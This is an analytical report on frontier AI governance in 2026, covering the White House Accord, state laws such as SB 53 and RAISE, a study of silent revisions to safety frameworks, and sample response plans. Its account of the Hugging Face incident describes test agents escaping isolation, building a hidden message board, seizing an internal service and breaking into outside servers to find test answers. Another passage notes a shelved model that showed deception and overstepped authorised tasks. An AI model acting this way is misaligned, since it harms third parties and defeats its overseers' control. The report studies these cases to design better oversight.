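The theory is less accurate for prisoner's dilemmas and similar games, where it predicts that talk will achieve nothing. David Sally pooled several decades of experiments in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995) and found that letting players talk raised cooperation by roughly 40 percentage points. Daniel Balliet's meta-analysis, *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010), found that face-to-face discussion had more than twice the effect of written messages. Response plans are written messages, which is another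 reason to go through them in person.

The pledges in Barrett and Dannenberg's climate game were written messages too. Nearly all the students kept them when the threshold was known, which made the game something like a stag hunt. Few did when the range of possible thresholds was widest, which made it a prisoner's dilemma. They had the same chance to make pledges in both cases, so the payoffs probably explain most of the difference. Developers' plans would probably follow the same pattern, with rivals learning most from plans for actions that the developer would want to take anyway once others did their part.

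### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

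1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during both training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives reports from the other three layers.

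The word "should" describes good practice but leaves open what any particular company will do, and when. The signatories did commit to the measures without waiting for a law, but the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and specifies no penalty or enforcer. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

By Farrell and Rabin's second test, a signature on the accord conveys little. Signing helps a company reassure the public and may spare it stricter rules, whether its audits are demanding or perfunctory. Cautious and reckless developers would therefore both sign, so a signature doesn't help anyone tell them apart. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes Amodei as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, yet Amodei signed the same text as competitors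 who have argued for moving fast.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, makes a related criticism in a Brookings article, *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026). He argues that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could therefore hire an auditor, ask it to examine very little, and truthfully claim to have kept its word.

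Defenders of the accord put more weight on its effect on the public and on the companies' attitudes. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, but Amodei called the accord only "a start".

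The theory of cheap talk offers a better defence than any of these. Companies that want compatible audits have to agree on what an audit should cover, and none gains much by misleading the others about which format it will use. Cheap talk works well for problems like that, and the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Because they signed together and in public, each knows the others have endorsed the same four layers, which gives them a common starting point. But they could agree on every detail of an audit and still not know whether a rival would pause.

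The accord would be of little help in an emergency. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents during testing in which models reached outside systems. The accord's first layer addresses such behaviour directly, but the signatories promised only to keep models from doing it and to fix the problems they find. The accord specifies no event that would trigger a response, so a company whose system a rogue model had entered could not tell from it whether or how quickly the developer would shut the model down.

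*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that in October the administration's new AI task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". That warning is also cheap talk unless the task force can punish a company and is willing to do so, and the accord gives it no power to punish.

### What a date adds

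The accord originally had no deadlines, so no company could be late. That changed on 3 December 2026, when the task force and the six companies agreed on the dates that Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists. How much an outsider could check once each deadline has passed varies a good deal:

| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could check |
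|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company says it has one |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether the company names an auditor, and whether the auditor confirms it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether the company has published them |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Very little, unless the company publishes the standards |
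| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have independent board members meet as a committee and check compliance | Almost nothing, since a company can aim to hold a meeting and not hold it |

The roadmap is the easiest commitment to check because the promised action is public. Hiring an auditor is the next easiest to check, but Stan points out that the audit itself has no deadline. A company could hire its auditor on 31 December, receive the first report in 2029, and still meet every date on the list.

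Amodei's promise in September to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic is easier to check in one respect. According to ABC News, the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, so they would know whether the company had let them in. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. But his promise had no date, so an outsider could not have said when OpenAI was late.

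A standard form would make omissions easier to notice. If the six companies publish roadmaps in six formats, a reader may miss that one leaves out biological risks, or may assume that the company covers them under another heading. A field for biological risks in every roadmap would make the gap obvious. The "If", "Then" and "With" fields in Mengesha's registry would do the same for response plans. A developer that promised to cut off a runaway model but committed no staff to do it would have to leave the "With" field empty or write something false in it.

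Dates and fields also make a promise harder to evade, although making it still requires no sacrifice. A developer that promised to "respond appropriately" can describe almost anything it does as a response. If it promised to revoke a model's access within an hour, and the access log shows that it took nine, it has to admit the failure or dispute the log.

None of this penalizes a developer for breaking its promise. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that continues while its rival restrains still gets 10 instead of 9, even if everyone can see that it broke its word. The White House deadlines have the same limit, because the accord carries no penalty for missing them (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). A company that has hired no auditor by 1 January may face awkward questions, but it will have saved the auditor's fee.

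## What do developers publish and file today, and do they keep to it?

The White House Accord carries no penalty, but California has been able to fine a large AI developer since January 2026 for failing to follow its own frontier safety framework. New York will gain the same power in January 2027. The European Union relies on a code of practice that companies sign voluntarily. These regimes show what governments can already get developers to file, although none of them collects response plans. How well developers have kept to their frameworks is also the best available guide to how well they would keep to a plan.

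### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) places its heaviest duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to the text in *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation. The New York State Senate's amended bill for the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same definitions and copies most of the duties.

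The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers who don't sign it are still subject to the EU's AI Act. Those with the most capable models must show in some other way that they meet the Act's binding obligations (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Code of Practice |
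|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published in July 2025; voluntary |
| Safety framework | Publish it online, follow it and review it every year | The same, but describe it "in detail" | Have one before putting a model on the market; assess it every year |
| Changes to the framework | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | The same | Send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog |
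| Risks from using models internally | Send a confidential summary to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | Send one to an office in the Department of Financial Services, normally every three months | No separate state-style summary |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Report within two days for grave damage to critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches |
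| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | None in the Code; under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In both states, developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The report summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

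The fine for breaking a framework gives a developer's promises only a little legal force. A penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company the Californian duty covers, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A developer can also avoid the fine by changing the promise first, which it can do without anyone's permission as long as it publishes and justifies the new text.

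The reporting rules would not cover some of the events that response plans are for. Suppose the runaway model in Mengesha's scenario has escaped but has not yet harmed anyone or anything. California counts the loss of control over a model as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. The developer would have to report this escape only if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. If a report is due, the state may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the law provides no route for passing it to the cloud provider.

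New York's law adds a registration duty. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it renews every two years. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* gives the penalty for failing to file as $1,000 a day. The statement names the company, its main owners and three people whom officials can contact. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed, but not their contacts, so a cloud provider with a runaway model on its servers could not use the list to find out whom to call. Like Mengesha's registry, this system has a prescribed form and a public record of who has filed, but the form doesn't cover what the company would do in an emergency.

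### Whether the state laws will last

The New York State Senate's page for the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) confirms the January start date. Registration opened in the autumn, and on 17 November the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that the new office in the Department of Financial Services can also make rules. The office might use that power to ask developers for more detail without another law.

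*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and the government checks what they say. California has had a year's start but has yet to decide how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort through incident reports.

In 2026, Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Unlike the other two states' laws, it requires an independent audit (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*).

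No federal law had overridden these statutes by early December 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, and KPMG (2026) warns that the order could lead to legal challenges. But overriding a state law generally takes an act of Congress, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

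The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill, would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Nobody has formally introduced it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). California's legislators have proposed further bills, including a set on independent oversight of frontier developers. A company deciding how much to invest in compliance therefore faces rules that could become stricter or disappear within a year or two.

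### What nobody has to file

California and New York both require developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, which is the closest either state comes to requiring a response plan. A developer could probably satisfy California with a general account of its procedures. Neither state's law nor the EU Code requires a developer to say what it would do in a scenario that other organisations are also planning for, or to show those organisations its answer. The duties apply only to developers, so the cloud provider and the public agency in the runaway-model example would not have to file anything.

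China's emergency system might accommodate such plans more easily. Chinese law, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, divides emergency work into four phases: prevention and preparation, watching for warning signs, response, and rebuilding. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued a guide that sorts generative AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

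Zhang and colleagues propose that Chinese regulators require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and maintain frontier safety policies within this system. They place the core of those policies in the first two phases, and say they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes. Organisations would write response plans, which are closer to fire escapes, in the first phase and use them in the third, when the cloud provider, the agency and the developer all have to act.

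### How much developers change without saying so

If a developer can lawfully rewrite its promises, a rewrite will mislead anyone who does not notice it. For example, if all the filers read a response plan in January and the developer rewrites it in June without their noticing, they have common knowledge of a plan that no longer exists. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how serious this problem is for frontier safety frameworks.

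Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of the frameworks from the twelve developers that have published one. Seven of the developers had published more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from these seven, coding 710 commitments in all. Any statement a developer made about its own conduct counted as a commitment, from "we must" to "we may".

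Zhu first recorded whether the newer version kept, strengthened, weakened or removed each commitment, or moved it to another document. Zhu also listed any new commitments. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firm the obligation was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a test result.

The next step was to compare each material change with the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. Zhu asked whether someone who read only that account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. The answers fell into three classes:

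| Change | The developer's account | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models | Stated both the old rule and the new one | Announced |
| Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to every twelve | Mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" | Partially announced |
| OpenAI reduced a promise of continued access for outside researchers and governments to a discretionary clause on outside evaluation | Did not mention it in any of twelve changelog entries | Silent |

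The strict measure counts a partial announcement as silence, while the lenient one does not. Developers published an account of eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 252 (64 per cent) were silent on the strict measure and 118 (30 per cent) on the lenient one. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

| Revision | Material changes | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
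|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |

These rates depend on how finely one divides the text. When Zhu counted whole sections of a framework, and treated a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent. Anyone can find an unannounced change by comparing the two published versions, so failing to announce a change is not the same as concealing it. But a hospital or a cloud provider that depends on several developers is unlikely to make that comparison every time one of them updates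 a document.

Of the 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions, 230 (75 per cent) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. For example, DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress accelerating substantially from 2020–2024 rates, and gave a doubling as an example. The next version referred only to "historical rates", though DeepMind said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

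The 75 per cent figure may make the frameworks' overall direction look worse than it is, because it leaves out 173 commitments that developers added. If every addition counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up 48 per cent of all changes. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it loosened a commitment in one respect and tightened it in another, but excluding those cases lowers the figure only from 75 to 70 per cent. Zhu did not judge whether each change was wise, and some weakenings may be sensible, for example when a developer learns that a test measures nothing useful.

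Developers were less forthcoming about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict measure, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, against 52 per cent of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Developers therefore referred to the two kinds of change about equally often, but their references to weakenings were vaguer. This need not be deliberate; Zhu notes that the people who write changelogs may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures.

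SB 53 has not obviously helped. The strict rate was 60 per cent for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67 per cent for the five after. Eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect. However, its wording allows a developer to justify a revision at length without listing what it changed.

The study's main limitation is that no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. Versions of Anthropic's model Claude assisted with the first pass, repeated it three times and coded a sample as a further check. Zhu, who had written the coding rules and knew the hypothesis, resolved disagreements. On what developers had announced, the models' coding of the sample matched Zhu's only moderately, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

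The disagreements affect the lenient rate more than the strict one. Re-examining the disputed cases cut the lenient rate from 53 per cent to 30, but the strict rate only from 67 to 64. The models' own strict rates on the sample were three to six points below Zhu's. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that a careful reader of the developers' accounts would miss the substance of more than half the changes, but it is much less certain how many they would miss entirely.

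### Anthropic's largest revision

Anthropic originally committed to pause whenever its safety procedures fell behind, but it dropped this commitment in stages. In version 2.0 of its policy, from October 2024, it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if the required safeguards were not ready. Zhu found no mention of this change in the changelog.

Version 2.2 still contained a narrower pause rule. If a model in training proved at least as capable as one that needed the company's third level of security, Anthropic would stop training it until that security was in place. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed this rule. Anthropic now promises to delay development as needed if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it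 has a significant lead.

Anthropic loosened much else in the same revision. Of the 60 existing commitments that changed materially, it strengthened 4 and weakened, removed or moved 56, while adding 26 new ones. These are some of the losses:

- Anthropic removed a commitment to delete a model's weights in certain security situations.
- It dropped a rule that called for a comprehensive assessment when a model had advanced by a set amount, or after six months of improvements. Risk reports every three to six months took its place. Anthropic announced the new schedule without saying that it had dropped the old trigger.
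- It stopped promising to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and did not mention this.
- It moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document. Its account of the revision never connected the two.

In explaining the main change, Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels of danger, and wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment". It kept the more demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which it thought would have to address those risks together.

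This reasoning has considerable merit. In the stag hunt between two developers, one that holds back alone gets the worst payoff, so a promise to pause regardless of what rivals do is hard to believe. Rivals and regulators learn more from a weaker promise that Anthropic would keep than from a stronger one it would abandon under pressure.

One objection to the revision is that Anthropic removed its pause commitment as the higher levels approached, just when the commitment would have started to constrain the company. METR had wanted developers to decide in advance when they would stop. Another objection is that rivals and regulators now have reason to discount Anthropic's other commitments, even the more achievable ones, because the company may treat them the same way.

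Zhu separately criticizes Anthropic for explaining why it had loosened its commitments without listing the ones it had changed. Anthropic's explanation ran to about 14,000 words but contained only three distinct items. The company has published marked-up comparisons for five other revisions, but not for this one, its largest. A regulator that relied on the security audits would have had to compare the two versions and then find the compliance document to learn where the audit commitment had gone.

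That compliance document's section on updates closely follows the wording of California's SB 53, which suggests that Anthropic wrote the document partly to satisfy the law. If California treats the document as Anthropic's official framework, the law may not cover the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic could change or even break that policy without risking a fine. Anthropic has also withdrawn the document's three earlier versions from its website, so outsiders cannot check the published changelog against them.

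### Whether developers keep their word

There is less evidence about companies breaking their promises than about companies rewriting them, because much of the relevant conduct happens inside the companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to measure compliance. It covers an older set of promises, scoring sixteen companies on eight voluntary commitments they made to the White House from July 2023 onward, including testing models before release and protecting model weights.

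OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, while the average score was a little over half. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The scores measure what companies had disclosed, so a company with a zero may have guarded its weights well and said nothing about it. Outsiders could not tell such a company from one that had done nothing, which is a serious weakness in a voluntary commitment even if every signatory kept it.

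In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI, including the EU's AI Act and American regulation of medical devices. Rost finds that frontier developers' voluntary commitments have the weakest institutional design of the six, but are the mechanism that actually operates for the most capable systems. The comparison rests on one analyst's judgement, and the new state laws have since introduced penalties for breaking some of these commitments.

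Developers do sometimes withhold a model to their own disadvantage. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters reported the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). According to The Wall Street Journal, the problems included greater deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

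Holding the model back is better evidence of OpenAI's willingness to show restraint than any announcement, because a developer that cared only about speed would have released it. It is harder to judge how much OpenAI gave up. The company had commercial reasons to wait too, since customers have little use for an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. The delay was also short, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

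Rivals can reasonably conclude that OpenAI is more likely than they had thought to hold back another model. But to plan around such a decision, they would need to know beforehand which test results would lead to it and what OpenAI would do next.

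## What must a plan say before anyone can hold its author to it?

Outsiders can hold a developer to a promise only if both sides would agree on whether the developer had kept it. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology recommended a similar test for the thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met one. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, collects complaints that existing thresholds fail this test. OpenAI's framework, for example, referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, and careful readers could disagree about whether a given model provided it.

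Even a perfectly defined trigger does not specify who has to act, how soon, or what happens if that person is asleep. Those details mattered a great deal at OpenAI in summer 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had turned off certain safeguards and tried to isolate the test from the internet. The AI agents reached the internet anyway. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

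OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week after it happened, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. But its staff had seen several warning signs:

| Date | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders handling the 5 July incident were still unaware of the message board |
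| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert that staff traced to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
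| 19 July | A security tool raised another alert | OpenAI began stopping the test, and linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July |

OpenAI believed its repairs in early July had solved the problem. Two days after it finished them, the agents rebuilt their message board by a completely different method, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI concedes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account OpenAI published the same day, uses the stronger "should have".

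OpenAI has promised to define which behaviours staff must escalate, how they should respond at each level of severity, and who may pause a test or approve a restart. Other developers, some of which have disclosed similar incidents, have reason to do the same. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

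### A developer's plan

The right-hand column below is a complete response plan for a similar event, with the developer and all details invented. The middle column gives wording that would let the developer claim to have kept its word almost no matter what it did.

| Field | Vague wording | Invented developer's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A serious safety incident | Scenario 14: during testing, our AI agents enter somebody else's computer system without permission |
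| Trigger, and who measures it | We become aware of concerning behaviour | An agent reaches the internet from a test that should have no access, or an outsider reports an intrusion from our network, whichever comes first. Any employee who learns of either must tell the security desk, which logs it and copies the entry to an outside evaluator |
| Deadline | Promptly | 30 minutes from the first log entry to stop the test, and 12 hours to finish the clean-up |
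| Action | Take appropriate steps | Stop every run of the test, disconnect the test network from the internet, and wipe and rebuild every machine the agents controlled |
| Decision-maker | Senior leadership | The security officer on duty, or the deputy if the officer does not answer within 10 minutes. Either can stop a test alone, but only the chief safety officer can approve a restart |
| Resources | Adequate staffing | Two responders on every shift, and a tool that stops all runs of a test at once |
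| Whom to notify | Relevant stakeholders | The owner of the outside system, within 4 hours of our identifying it. The regulator's incident desk, within 24 hours of our confirming the intrusion |
| Exceptions | Where circumstances require | The officer may let the test continue after establishing, within the 30 minutes, that the alert was false. The evaluator receives the evidence the same day |
| Expiry | We review our policies regularly | 30 June 2027 |
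| Changes | We have refined our procedures | Since version 1, we have cut the time for stopping a test from 2 hours to 30 minutes, and extended the time for telling the regulator from 12 hours to 24 |

The developer's plan is triggered when an agent reaches the internet, one step before the break-in the developer fears. In a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky recommends a similar buffer for capability tests, so that the developer acts when a model is getting close to a dangerous capability. A buffer would have helped OpenAI, whose staff saw agents reaching the internet more than six weeks before the break-in. But different people ran the response, so the invented plan makes every employee who sees an agent reach the internet responsible for reporting it to the security desk.

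A deadline also needs a starting point. "Within 24 hours" could mean 24 hours from the first alert or from when the developer is sure what happened. At OpenAI, 23 days passed between the alert of 27 June and the discovery of the link to Hugging Face.

The developer gives the power to stop a test and the power to restart it to different people because a mistake in each has different consequences. If the duty officer stops a test needlessly, the company loses some time, but restarting too early can put agents back in an environment that nobody yet understands, as happened on 7 July. It is better to name a post than a person in this field, since people change jobs, but the regulator should also have a current name and telephone number.

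The promise to stop a test within 30 minutes would be empty if the developer had no way to carry it out. OpenAI began stopping the hacking test on 19 or 20 July. On 23 July it reported that all work with the responsible family of models had been shut down, but on 29 July it found one more version running. It is now building a tool that can identify and halt tests across the company. A developer without such a tool should promise a longer deadline.

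With an expiry date and a list of changes, other organisations know when to check the plan again and what has changed. Revising the plan without announcing it would be a particular problem here, because a regulator that missed the change from 12 hours to 24 would expect a call 12 hours too early.

### The regulator's plan

A regulator that wants to hear about intrusions quickly has to consider what a report will cost the developer. Suppose a developer thinks a hidden intrusion has a 40 per cent chance of coming to light, and the fine for hiding it would be $10 million. The expected fine for hiding it is then $4 million. A developer that cares only about money will hide the intrusion if the fine for a self-reported intrusion is $5 million, but will report it promptly if doing so means no fine.

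Mengesha suggests that regulators could be more lenient with organisations that file good plans. The hypothetical regulator below instead offers leniency for prompt reporting, and states the limits of that leniency in advance.

| Field | Invented regulator's plan |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Scenario 14 |
| Trigger, and who measures it | Anyone reports such an intrusion to our incident desk, which logs the time |
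| Deadline | One hour to reply, and 24 hours for inspectors to arrive |
| Action | Warn other organisations that the agents may have reached, and copy the affected machines as evidence |
| Decision-maker | The head of the incident desk, or the deputy on duty |
| Resources | Four inspectors, and a telephone line that staff answer day and night |
| Whom to notify | The national cybersecurity agency, within 2 hours |
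| What we will not do | We will not fine a developer for the intrusion, or order it to stop unrelated work, if it reports within 24 hours of its first log entry and leaves the affected machines untouched until our inspectors have copied them |
| Exceptions | This promise does not protect a developer that lies to us or destroys evidence |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027 |
| Changes | None (version 1) |

The developer has promised to wipe the affected machines within 12 hours, but the inspectors may take 24 hours to arrive, and the regulator will waive the fine only if the inspectors find the machines untouched. The developer could therefore destroy the evidence and lose the waiver if it follows its plan, or miss its own deadline if it waits for the inspectors. Fast cleaning and careful collection of evidence are both reasonable aims, and neither the developer nor the regulator could have found the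 conflict by rereading only its own plan.

The problem is easy to fix once somebody notices it. The developer can disconnect the machines, make a complete copy while the outside evaluator watches, and then rebuild them, and the regulator can agree to accept that copy. OpenAI did something similar on 5 July, when it took the compromised service offline and preserved its storage. Its later rebuild cleared the agents' message board from the live service, so without a preserved copy, investigators would have lost a good record of how the agents worked together.

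The reporting deadlines also conflict. The developer counts its 24 hours from when it confirms an intrusion, but the regulator counts from the first log entry. A developer that spends two days investigating an alert could report the intrusion an hour after confirming it, believing it was early, and learn that its protection had expired the day before. The regulator could solve this by accepting a one-sentence preliminary report, such as "One of our agents has reached the internet and we do not yet know what it did."

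### Choosing a trigger

The invented developer's trigger combines an observation by its own staff with a report from outside. It could also have used a measure of its model's capabilities or a count of past incidents. All of these can fail, though in different ways:

| Trigger | How a developer could game it | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability measure, such as a score on a hacking test | Make little effort to get the model's best performance | The model has memorised similar problems | The model would do better with other prompts or tools |
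| Incident count, such as five unauthorised connections in a month | Monitor less, or define incidents narrowly | Harmless faults count as much as break-ins | The first incident is already a disaster |
| Outside report, such as a complaint from a victim | Difficult, unless the developer can keep victims quiet | An outsider is mistaken or malicious | The victim notices nothing, or cannot tell whose agents were responsible |

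Capability measures can give the earliest warning, because a developer can test a model before it does any harm. But in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

Worse, incident counts penalise developers for monitoring their agents. Suppose agents at each of two companies make ten unauthorised connections in a month. One company monitors all its tests and logs ten incidents, while the other monitors a fifth of its tests and logs two. A trigger of five incidents would stop work only at the more careful company. Monitoring can make a large difference to what a developer detects. Before July, OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of many of its agents, but not in the hacking test. It later found that its current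 monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

A developer has much less control over reports from outside. Mengesha wants triggers to depend partly on such evidence, including measures of harm to society, as well as on technical tests. But outside reports tend to come late. Hugging Face published its announcement three days after the intrusion ended, and OpenAI did not recognise its own agents in it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but neither company made the connection until 20 July, when they found that they were investigating the same stolen credentials. An outside report is therefore a useful backstop, provided the recipient can quickly compare its details with the company's own records.

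The best trigger for a plan about escaped agents is probably a specific event that either insiders or outsiders can report. Capability measures are better suited to plans for restraint, in which the developer must act before anything goes wrong.

### A common yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a capability measure that every frontier AI developer could use. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

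A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each token that might come next. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next at position *i*, its log-perplexity over *N* tokens is

−(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ), where *n* = *N*.

Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score about 0.69. Developers also call the score the model's loss and measure it after pretraining. This is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text.

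Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at scores of around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would commit not to cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits on 30 November, with safeguards in place before each step up.

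A shared limit would be an if-then commitment with a number as its trigger, which is much better than a trigger like "meaningfully improved assistance". Developers can also watch the number approach the limit, though they may not have long to prepare. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken OpenAI eleven months at the earlier rate but would take about seven weeks at the recent one, which is very little time for several companies to agree on a milestone and on who should check it.

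Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it, because it leaves out much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the second stage of training, in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code.

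Perplexity doesn't capture every gain in capability. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss after pretraining but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, and a limit on loss would have treated the two models alike.

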